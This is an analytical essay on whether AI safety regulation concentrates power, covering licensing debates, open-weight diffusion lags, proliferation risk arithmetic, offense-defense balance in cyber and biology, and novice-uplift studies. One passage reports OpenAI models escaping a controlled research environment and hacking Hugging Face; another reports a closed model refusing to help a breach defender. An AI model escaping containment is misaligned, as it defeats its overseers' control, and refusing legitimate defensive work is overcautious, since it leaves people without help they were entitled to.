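# How AI safety advocates answer the charge that their proposals concentrate power

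## The charge and the proposals it is aimed at

Since 2023, a loose group of researchers, organizations and company leaders have asked governments for binding rules on the most capable AI models, which they think could lead to catastrophe. These safety advocates disagree about which rules to adopt. Their critics share the complaint that the rules, whatever their effect on safety, would leave powerful AI with a few companies and governments that nobody else can check. This concentration of power may be economic, political or military.

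The dispute is about frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer trains one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the output is good. This takes many specialized chips. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, may have cost around $100 million to train. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and some proposed rules apply only above a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. The companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

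A trained model's weights are a file. The developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access to the model's answers, as OpenAI does through ChatGPT. It can then filter requests, change the model or cut off a customer. Or it can publish the file, which makes the model "open weights". Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, which can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the file back, because the copies are on other people's machines. For a long time the best open models trailed the best closed ones. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), a survey of that summer's competing policy proposals, describes the shock when a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download.

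### Licensing, transparency and testing

Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. A 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, brought the idea into public discussion. It raised the possibility of "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI", alongside a milder option in which a supervisor would identify and penalize violations.

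Transparency rules require much less. Developers must publish their safety plans and test results and report incidents. A regulator can punish false or missing statements but has no say over whether or when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is a law of this kind.

Pre-deployment testing is harder to classify. It means checking a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens, before the public gets it. If the test is voluntary, or the tester can only write a report, it is close to a transparency measure. If the test is compulsory and the tester can block the release, it is close to a license, and critics tend to treat it as one.

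Most of the proposals of summer 2026 were about testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose voluntary reviews might later become binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing. *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, from the business newsletter Signal/Noise, reports that his proposal included a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a government power to block deployment. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

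### The argument in four premises

The fullest statement of the charge is still an early one. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, set out to find the weak points of the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper. Jeremy Howard is a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning. The argument comes down to something like this:

1. Restricting the most capable models leaves only a few people with full access to them.
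2. Full access confers far more power than a metered service does.
3. Those few will misuse the power, or people who want to misuse it will capture the companies and regulators that hold it.
4. Wide access would have let the rest of society defend itself.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A developer required to give such a guarantee could comply only by withholding the weights and offering a narrow, supervised service. An open model trained on the same data could never meet the requirement, because any user could fine-tune it for anything. A licensing law could therefore end the open release of frontier models even if it didn't mention open release.

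The essay also argues that the restrictions would fail. Thieves and blackmailers would get hold of weights, rich firms would train their own models, and volunteers might pool their gaming hardware to do the same. This is in tension with the worry that only a few would hold the models. Howard reconciles the two by arguing that big companies, governments and organized crime would end up with the full models, while law-abiding people without $100 million would not. That position is coherent, but it describes an oligopoly whose models leak, and better security might be as good a remedy for that as open release.

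Howard argues that full access to a model is valuable because its holder can study the model's internals, alter its weights, and use it without limits to build its successor, none of which a customer of a service can do. The last of these matters most, because it would let a developer that is ahead get further ahead. There is now some evidence for this. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra, a model it had not yet released, with research leaps on ten major open mathematical problems. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten's observation that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In both cases the advantage came from having the model early, so a developer that later publishes its weights can have the same head start.

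The claim about misuse comes from a separate, slightly earlier source. In May 2023, AI company leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the chief danger in the history of technology has been the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. They thought a "rogue human" using AI was a likelier and earlier threat than a rogue AI. They wrote that the industry leaders who had signed were the people best placed to accumulate such power, and that the rules those leaders wanted would "further cement" it.

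Howard adds that once an organization holds something this valuable, people who want power will work to get inside it, so the founders' good intentions offer little protection. A regulator that decides who may build the most powerful technology on Earth would attract the same people, and the firms it oversees would have strong reasons to try to bend it to their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on general tendencies, and neither essay shows an AI company or an AI regulator behaving this way.

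The claim about self-defense matters more than it may seem to, because without it the rest of the argument shows only that restriction has a downside, which a safety advocate could accept as justified. Howard supports the claim by analogy with open-source software, where publishing the code let a large community find and fix flaws, and by suggesting that most people are not malicious and would use strong models to protect one another. Signal/Noise gives a small example from 2026. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a breach, a leading American closed model refused to help because it could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company turned to an open model, GLM-5.2.

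An incident in July 2026 counts against Howard's argument that the law should regulate the uses of models rather than their development. The essay holds that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, recounts that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. One could reply that running a model in a research environment is already a use, but then a law about uses has to cover work inside the laboratory, which is most of what the white paper proposed.

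Howard argues that if AI stops short of overwhelming power, the rules are unnecessary and do tolerable damage to competition, but if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, they hand control of it to a few. Either way, Howard would prefer liability for harmful uses, checks on high-risk applications, and a duty to disclose when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. The essay also assured readers that there was time, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That estimate looks less plausible now, but this does little to weaken the charge, since the argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful.

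### The exchange of August 2026

A blunter version of the charge appeared three years later on the *All-In* podcast. The investor Gavin Baker of Atreides Management said several people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him that Amodei said Anthropic might at some point be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, called it "completely false". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Baker thanked Douglas for the correction and said the larger issue was how many serious people found the story believable.

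It is hearsay, and Baker's later argument does not depend on it. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, Baker saw only two ways to handle a dangerous technology. Society can decide that AI is too dangerous to spread, and so concentrate it in the hands of a few companies and politicians, or decide that it is too dangerous to concentrate, and so spread it as widely as possible. Baker preferred to spread it, arguing that betting on the benevolence of absolute power has rarely turned out well.

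David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to win strict rules that it can meet and its competitors cannot. He said a federal testing agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. He argued that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead without that constraint. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, and "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

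Amodei replied on X on August 15 that having to either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely is "a false choice", because regulation's effect on power depends on what it contains. He wrote that courts can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does, and that good institutions can "vest power in ideas rather than people". He said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and spare those catching up, for instance by exempting smaller firms and testing frontier models more rigorously than the rest. He also said that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open weights merely shift some of that power toward whoever owns the most chips.

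The choice is false only if there can be a lasting body with real authority over AI that neither the companies nor the politicians can control. Courts, Amodei's example, show that such a body is possible, but not that an AI regulator would be like one. His preferred model gives reason for doubt. He has endorsed something like FINRA, the private, member-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers, and Signal/Noise points out that the industry holds ten of the 22 seats on FINRA's board. Sacks has not been entirely consistent about self-regulation. In July, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, he called a self-regulatory organization "infinitely better" than a new agency. By August 21 he was attacking the FINRA-style proposal, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

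Everyone in this exchange had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a free rival of similar quality threatens its business. Kahn put its annualized revenue at the time at $65 billion and its May valuation at $965 billion, with a public share offering in preparation. It was the only big closed-model company that did not sign a July letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organized in support of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on the same business model. It also reports that Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called less capable open models "a public good". On the other side, Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Baker is also a professional investor, and complained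 that Amodei's warnings were feeding opposition to data centers. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

Still, people's motives are a poor guide to whether they are right. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he nonetheless warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly.

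In September Amodei went further, committing Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and asking governments to require the same of every frontier company. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, responded by proposing a law that would instead require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold would exempt internal and research models. That exemption is large if Howard is right about the value of full access, because a company could keep its best model for itself and release the next best.

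### Company power, state power and open science

People who make this charge often mean different things by it, and an answer that satisfies one critic can make matters worse for another.

Some critics worry that the proposals would concentrate power in companies. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI firms asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. From a quite different political direction, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big developers' request for an antitrust exemption to hold joint safety talks "a ruse".

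Others fear the state, and an example came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require a license before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for everyone worldwide. The restriction was temporary, but the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models. The department used powers it already had, so the episode is not evidence about licensing laws themselves. But it shows how easily a government can close off a model when a single company controls all access to it. The government could not have done this if the model's weights had been published.

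A third complaint concerns research. Howard feared a frontier "inaccessible to everyone who doesn't work at a small number of companies". Outside scientists could not then examine the best models or check the developers' claims about them. Howard observed that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building dangerous systems by saying that nobody can understand the risks without access to the best models, and an academic could make the same argument. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, extends the complaint to who gets to build and take part at all.

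A rule that exempts small firms partly addresses the fear of an oligopoly but does nothing about an overbearing government. A strong public regulator restrains companies by giving officials more power, which is what Sacks objects to. Guaranteed access for university researchers would help science but leave the companies in control of the models.

Safety advocates give three kinds of reply. They argue that spreading dangerous AI is worse than limiting it to a few holders, that the rules they want would apply to very few developers, and that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, so rules can restrain whoever holds that power.

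## The argument that spreading dangerous capabilities is the greater threat

Safety advocates do not usually deny that restricting a model leaves fewer people with full access to it. For the most dangerous models, many of them regard that as the point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities could let a small group kill thousands of people or shut down services that a society depends on.
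2. If enough people hold such a capability, a few of them will use it.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
4. Governments can watch and deter a handful of holders, but not thousands.

Advocates conclude that proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to many actors, is a greater danger than leaving the capability with a few. The premises don't strictly establish this, because the few might also do enormous harm. They are still a good starting point, though their defenders don't all hold them in the same way.

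Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come closest to holding all four. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They cite engineered pathogens and attacks on power and water systems as means of mass harm. As an example of a group that would use such means, they give Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The cult's expertise was limited, but AI could supply what such a group lacks. A pathogen, unlike a nerve agent such as sarin, also makes copies of itself.

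In an earlier paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) thought that the models of that year were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms. They advised developers and governments to assume that the next generation might be.

The claim that a few holders of a capability will misuse it rests mostly on common sense. Yoshua Bengio (2025), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that there are people "who might want to see humanity disappear", and that such a person could simply instruct a powerful model to pursue destructive goals. None of these authors estimates how many such people there are.

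Advocates who make this argument agree most that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and this is hard to dispute. Seger and colleagues point out that publishing a safer version does not make up for a flawed release, because users can keep the old one, and malicious users have every reason to. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio compared publishing the weights of a very capable model to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

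Hendrycks and Bengio disagree about whether a few holders would be safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments can deter one another, because a state that tried to dominate AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what they can obtain. Bengio is much less comfortable with a few holders. He expects the cost of training to leave very few organizations at the frontier, "giving them immense power", and he would force them to include outside stakeholders in their governance and open their work to scrutiny. He has also granted that open weights share power. He therefore treats the fourth premise as something governments still have to make true.

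None of them argues that a single actor should hold dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI because rivals would attack it rather than wait for it to succeed. They also prefer liability and mandatory government testing to licensing, because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. So someone can fully accept the proliferation argument and still reject the licensing proposals that provoked Howard.

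### Ten holders or ten thousand

The number of holders matters so much to this argument because each additional holder raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each of N holders independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Each holder causes none with probability 1 − p, so all N cause none with probability (1 − p)^N. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

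| Yearly chance per holder (p) | Risk with 10 holders | Risk with 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

If each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, increasing the number of holders from ten to 10,000 raises the yearly risk from about 0.1% to about 63%. Over a decade, the risk rises from about 1% to near certainty.

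Let q be the yearly probability that a sole controller of the technology abuses its power, and assume that such abuse and a catastrophe from misuse are equally bad. On the top row of the table, a sole controller is safer than 10,000 holders if q is below 63%, a condition that almost any dictator would meet. But a sole controller is safer than ten holders only if q is below 0.1%, and it is hard to think of an institution that deserves that much trust. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a few holders are safer than either many or one, provided that the few do not join forces against everyone else.

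I would not take them at face value, and a safety advocate shouldn't either. When p is small, the comparison depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of catastrophes per year, and nobody has measured p. In the middle row, a sole controller with a 2% chance of abusing its power is more dangerous than 10,000 holders. In the bottom row, any chance above 0.01% is enough. Two people who agree on every other step of this argument can reach opposite conclusions because their guesses about p differ by a factor of 10,000.

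The formula also leaves out deterrence. A large company with assets to lose and a government watching it probably has a lower p than an anonymous downloader. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken the threat of punishment. Deterrence is a reason to have few holders but not a single one, since a sole controller faces no rival strong enough to deter it.

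The formula also leaves out defense. A group of 10,000 holders would include software maintainers, hospitals and security firms, who would use the model to protect themselves and others. For 10,000 holders to be as safe as ten, their combined defenses would have to cut p by a factor of 1,000, to 1 in 10 million. Nobody can rule that out in general, because the effect of defense depends on how much each kind of attack favors the attacker.

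Finally, holders do not act independently. If a war drives many of them to attack at once, catastrophes will cluster in the same years, so a year with at least one will be less likely than the formula implies, but worse when it happens. Imitation makes further attacks more likely, because one successful attack can teach and encourage others.

### How fast capabilities spread

All of this assumes somebody can keep N small. So far, capabilities have stayed with the developers of closed models for only a matter of months.

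The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete.

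The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open model, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier.

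The model that alarmed Silicon Valley was its predecessor, Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks itself, so they are bound to flatter its model. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind the frontier, which is an ordinary lag for an open model, but a three-month-old frontier model could do more than before.

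The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Hacking ability also seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model at hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These measurements all start from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had it for some time before then.

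Publishing a model's weights also doesn't let everyone run it immediately. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes as a brutal hardware hurdle. But an attacker can rent the hardware. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the chips to run it rented for about $4 an hour, and they noted that some attacks might need only a few answers from a model. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. So access spreads in stages, first to people who can rent a cluster of chips and later to anyone with a good gaming computer.

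### What a delay is worth

If capabilities spread anyway, restriction only postpones the danger. In the top row of the table, a four-month delay avoids a 28% chance of catastrophe, but the full risk then returns unless someone has used the delay to reduce p.

Advocates mostly accept that limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities is a temporary measure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation doesn't permanently solve malicious use, but gives governments time to harden critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Seger and colleagues argue that some models will be too risky to release "at least initially", but may become safe to release as society's defenses improve.

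The best test case so far is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, under a program called Project Glasswing. On August 14 Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks and had weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledges in its documentation that these abilities had developed faster than expected.

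The restriction therefore gained between four and five months, during which, according to Fasano and colleagues, the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a substantial result for a short delay, but it is easy to overrate because a flaw remains dangerous until the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. A few months would achieve much less against a new pathogen, since vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare than software patches.

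Delaying each new model in turn also means that defenders with the newest model face attackers whose model is some months older, even though every capability eventually gets out. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic decided in Project Glasswing, and much of the critics' objection is to a private company deciding who may use the strongest tools. In 2023, Seger and colleagues expected developers to favor outside researchers who would serve the developers' market interests, and suggested that an independent body with many stakeholders could decide on access instead.

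It is unclear how much a law could lengthen the delay. The lags that Epoch AI and others have measured arose while developers were free to publish their weights, so they reflect money, chips, talent and the developers' own choices. They are therefore only weak evidence that regulation can lengthen the delay.

### Marginal risk and resilience

Critics have long complained that people who warn about open models count dangers that would exist without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. They reviewed research on misuse in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found it generally too limited to show how much risk open models added. In the arithmetic, p should include only catastrophes that would not have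 happened without the model.

This demand is fair, and advocates had already conceded much of the factual point. Bengio wrote in 2024 that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm at the time, partly because it let academics do safety research. The advocates' claim was about later models, and some of the missing evidence has since arrived. By 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues could cite systems that outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks, although doing well on a test is far from producing a weapon. The change in cybersecurity is easier to see. According to Z.ai's figures, which KIberblick reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. The 2024 review is best read as an accurate description of the models available at the time.

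Its test is still useful, and it can favor release. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, an American open model with slightly weaker hacking skills would add little danger. But each release also raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of models, each only a little more dangerous than what was already public, could add up to an increase in danger that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

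A more ambitious objection is that nonproliferation is the wrong strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that governments cannot keep AI capabilities from spreading, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think the attempt makes society brittle, because a single leak can undo safety that depends on a few companies keeping control of their models. In the meantime, the policy concentrates power. They favor resilience instead, which means strengthening the defenses that protect people from misused models, whoever has the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later accepted that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but they still called societal resilience the most neglected defense against its risks.

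Advocates reply that the two strategies are compatible, and that restriction buys time to build resilience. I find this persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether to strengthen defenses before a capability spreads or to let it spread and adapt. Strengthening them first is obviously preferable if people will do it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments will invest once AI is prominent in public debate and making their economies richer. A sceptic could reply that governments tend to prepare for dangers they can already see, and that a successful restriction keeps this danger out of sight. Project Glasswing supports the advocates' case, since the defenders started work before comparable models were public. But it was one company's initiative, in a field where repairs are comparatively cheap.

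### Stolen weights and foreign developers

Restriction also fails if somebody steals the model's weights. Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks, and pointed out that Meta had given its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, yet the weights were on the public internet a week later. If each of ten holders has a 5% chance per year of letting its weights leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. Better security and fewer holders would both lower that figure, so concern about theft gives advocates a reason to favor the concentration that critics fear.

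Hendrycks and colleagues answer that it matters a great deal who steals a model's weights. They think keeping weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services is implausible. It would take years of extreme effort, and would probably mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. If two rival governments steal copies, N rises from 10 to 12, and the risk on the top row rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. A public leak raises N to thousands. The distinction between theft by a government and a public leak is sound as long as the government keeps the stolen model secret.

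Foreign developers who can train strong models themselves don't have to steal them, and some publish the weights. According to Raschka, on December 3, 2026 the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind closed models, while the leading Chinese one was three months behind. An American law against publishing frontier weights would not have applied to the best open model in the world, because it was Chinese.

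Amodei takes this into account. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he argued that banning Chinese open models in the United States would do little about the real threat, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. To slow developers abroad, he also asked for tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The United States already restricted some chip exports when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared. Those restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but they did not stop them from coming within months of the frontier.

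Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, inspired by the Biological Weapons Convention. They argue that no government gains when terrorists acquire such a model, and that rivals can cooperate out of self-preservation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on weapons of mass destruction. Z.ai hesitated for two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, which is a slight sign that Chinese developers share some of the concern.

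Bengio thinks verification is the hardest part of any such treaty, because software is easy to change and hide. One remedy he discusses is building advanced chips that run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority. He acknowledges that this could fail if training became many times cheaper, and treats it as one layer of protection among several. If it worked, the authority that approved the code would hold extraordinary power.

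## Whether attack or defense gains more in biology and cybersecurity

Howard's case for openness depends on the empirical claim that wide access to AI would let society defend itself. That claim could be true for some dangers and false for others. If everyone has a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who fix software can use it too, but it is much less obvious how potential victims of a pathogen could use a model that is good at designing pathogens to protect themselves.

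Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that people often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1. But the ratio can change as both sides spend more. Half a wall along a border does little because attackers can go around it, so money spent finishing the wall achieves far more than money spent starting it.

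### How the balance changes as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, that the attacker finds A of them at random, and that the defender independently finds and fixes D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a probability of 1 − D/N of having escaped the defender, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (1 − D/N) zero days. For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

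| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 | 90 | 5 |

If attackers and defenders both go from finding 10 of 100 flaws to finding 50, attackers gain. If both then reach 90, the attackers' advantage falls back to its original level, and defenders who found all 100 would leave attackers nothing to exploit. So critics may be right that giving everyone very strong tools would make software safer, and advocates may be right that security would get worse first. A head start for defenders avoids that worse period. If defenders find 50 flaws while attackers still find only 10, and reach 90 by the time attackers reach 50, the number of zero days falls to five and stays there.

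The model is about effort rather than the number of people with access, so wider access raises A and D together only if defenders adopt the tools as eagerly as attackers and fix what they find. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is a strong assumption now that AI writes so much software. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

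Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers most when they have the skill to use a discovery but would not have made it themselves. It helps defenders if many people will work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread. Software flaws tend to meet all three conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it can install automatically over the internet. Some viruses are harder to defend against, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote.

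Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI at first held back in 2019. OpenAI's critics argued from computer security, where disclosure often helps the defense. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that it applied, and that openness probably brought weaker security benefits in AI. The same objection applies to Howard's analogy with open-source software, which is quite good for a model that finds software flaws but poor for one that helps design a biological virus.

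### A fast attack and a slow defense

According to Amodei, the open-weights letter that Nvidia organized in July 2026 claimed that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement that Anthropic published that month, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought the opposite of these claims was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defense would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compared the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that rushed COVID-19 vaccines into use.

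The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of that publication, but testing took most of the year, and vaccinating half the world took roughly another year. So AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten the stage that was already shortest. An attacker doesn't have to run clinical trials or persuade anyone to accept an injection.

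Amodei also wants to speed up the slower stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He notes that reforming approvals may help with biodefense. Faster approvals would narrow the gap, but manufacturing and distribution would still take time.

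There is little direct evidence on whether biology favors attack or defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that the leading developers' better models may not provide protection, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

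### What AI does for beginners

A fast attack is a new danger only if AI lets people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Researchers have tested this by giving beginners biological tasks and comparing those with AI to those with only the internet.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The participants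 knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user could probably have got better results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

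Results from real laboratories are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which brought 153 novices into a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. Everyone attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI got further through the individual steps, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

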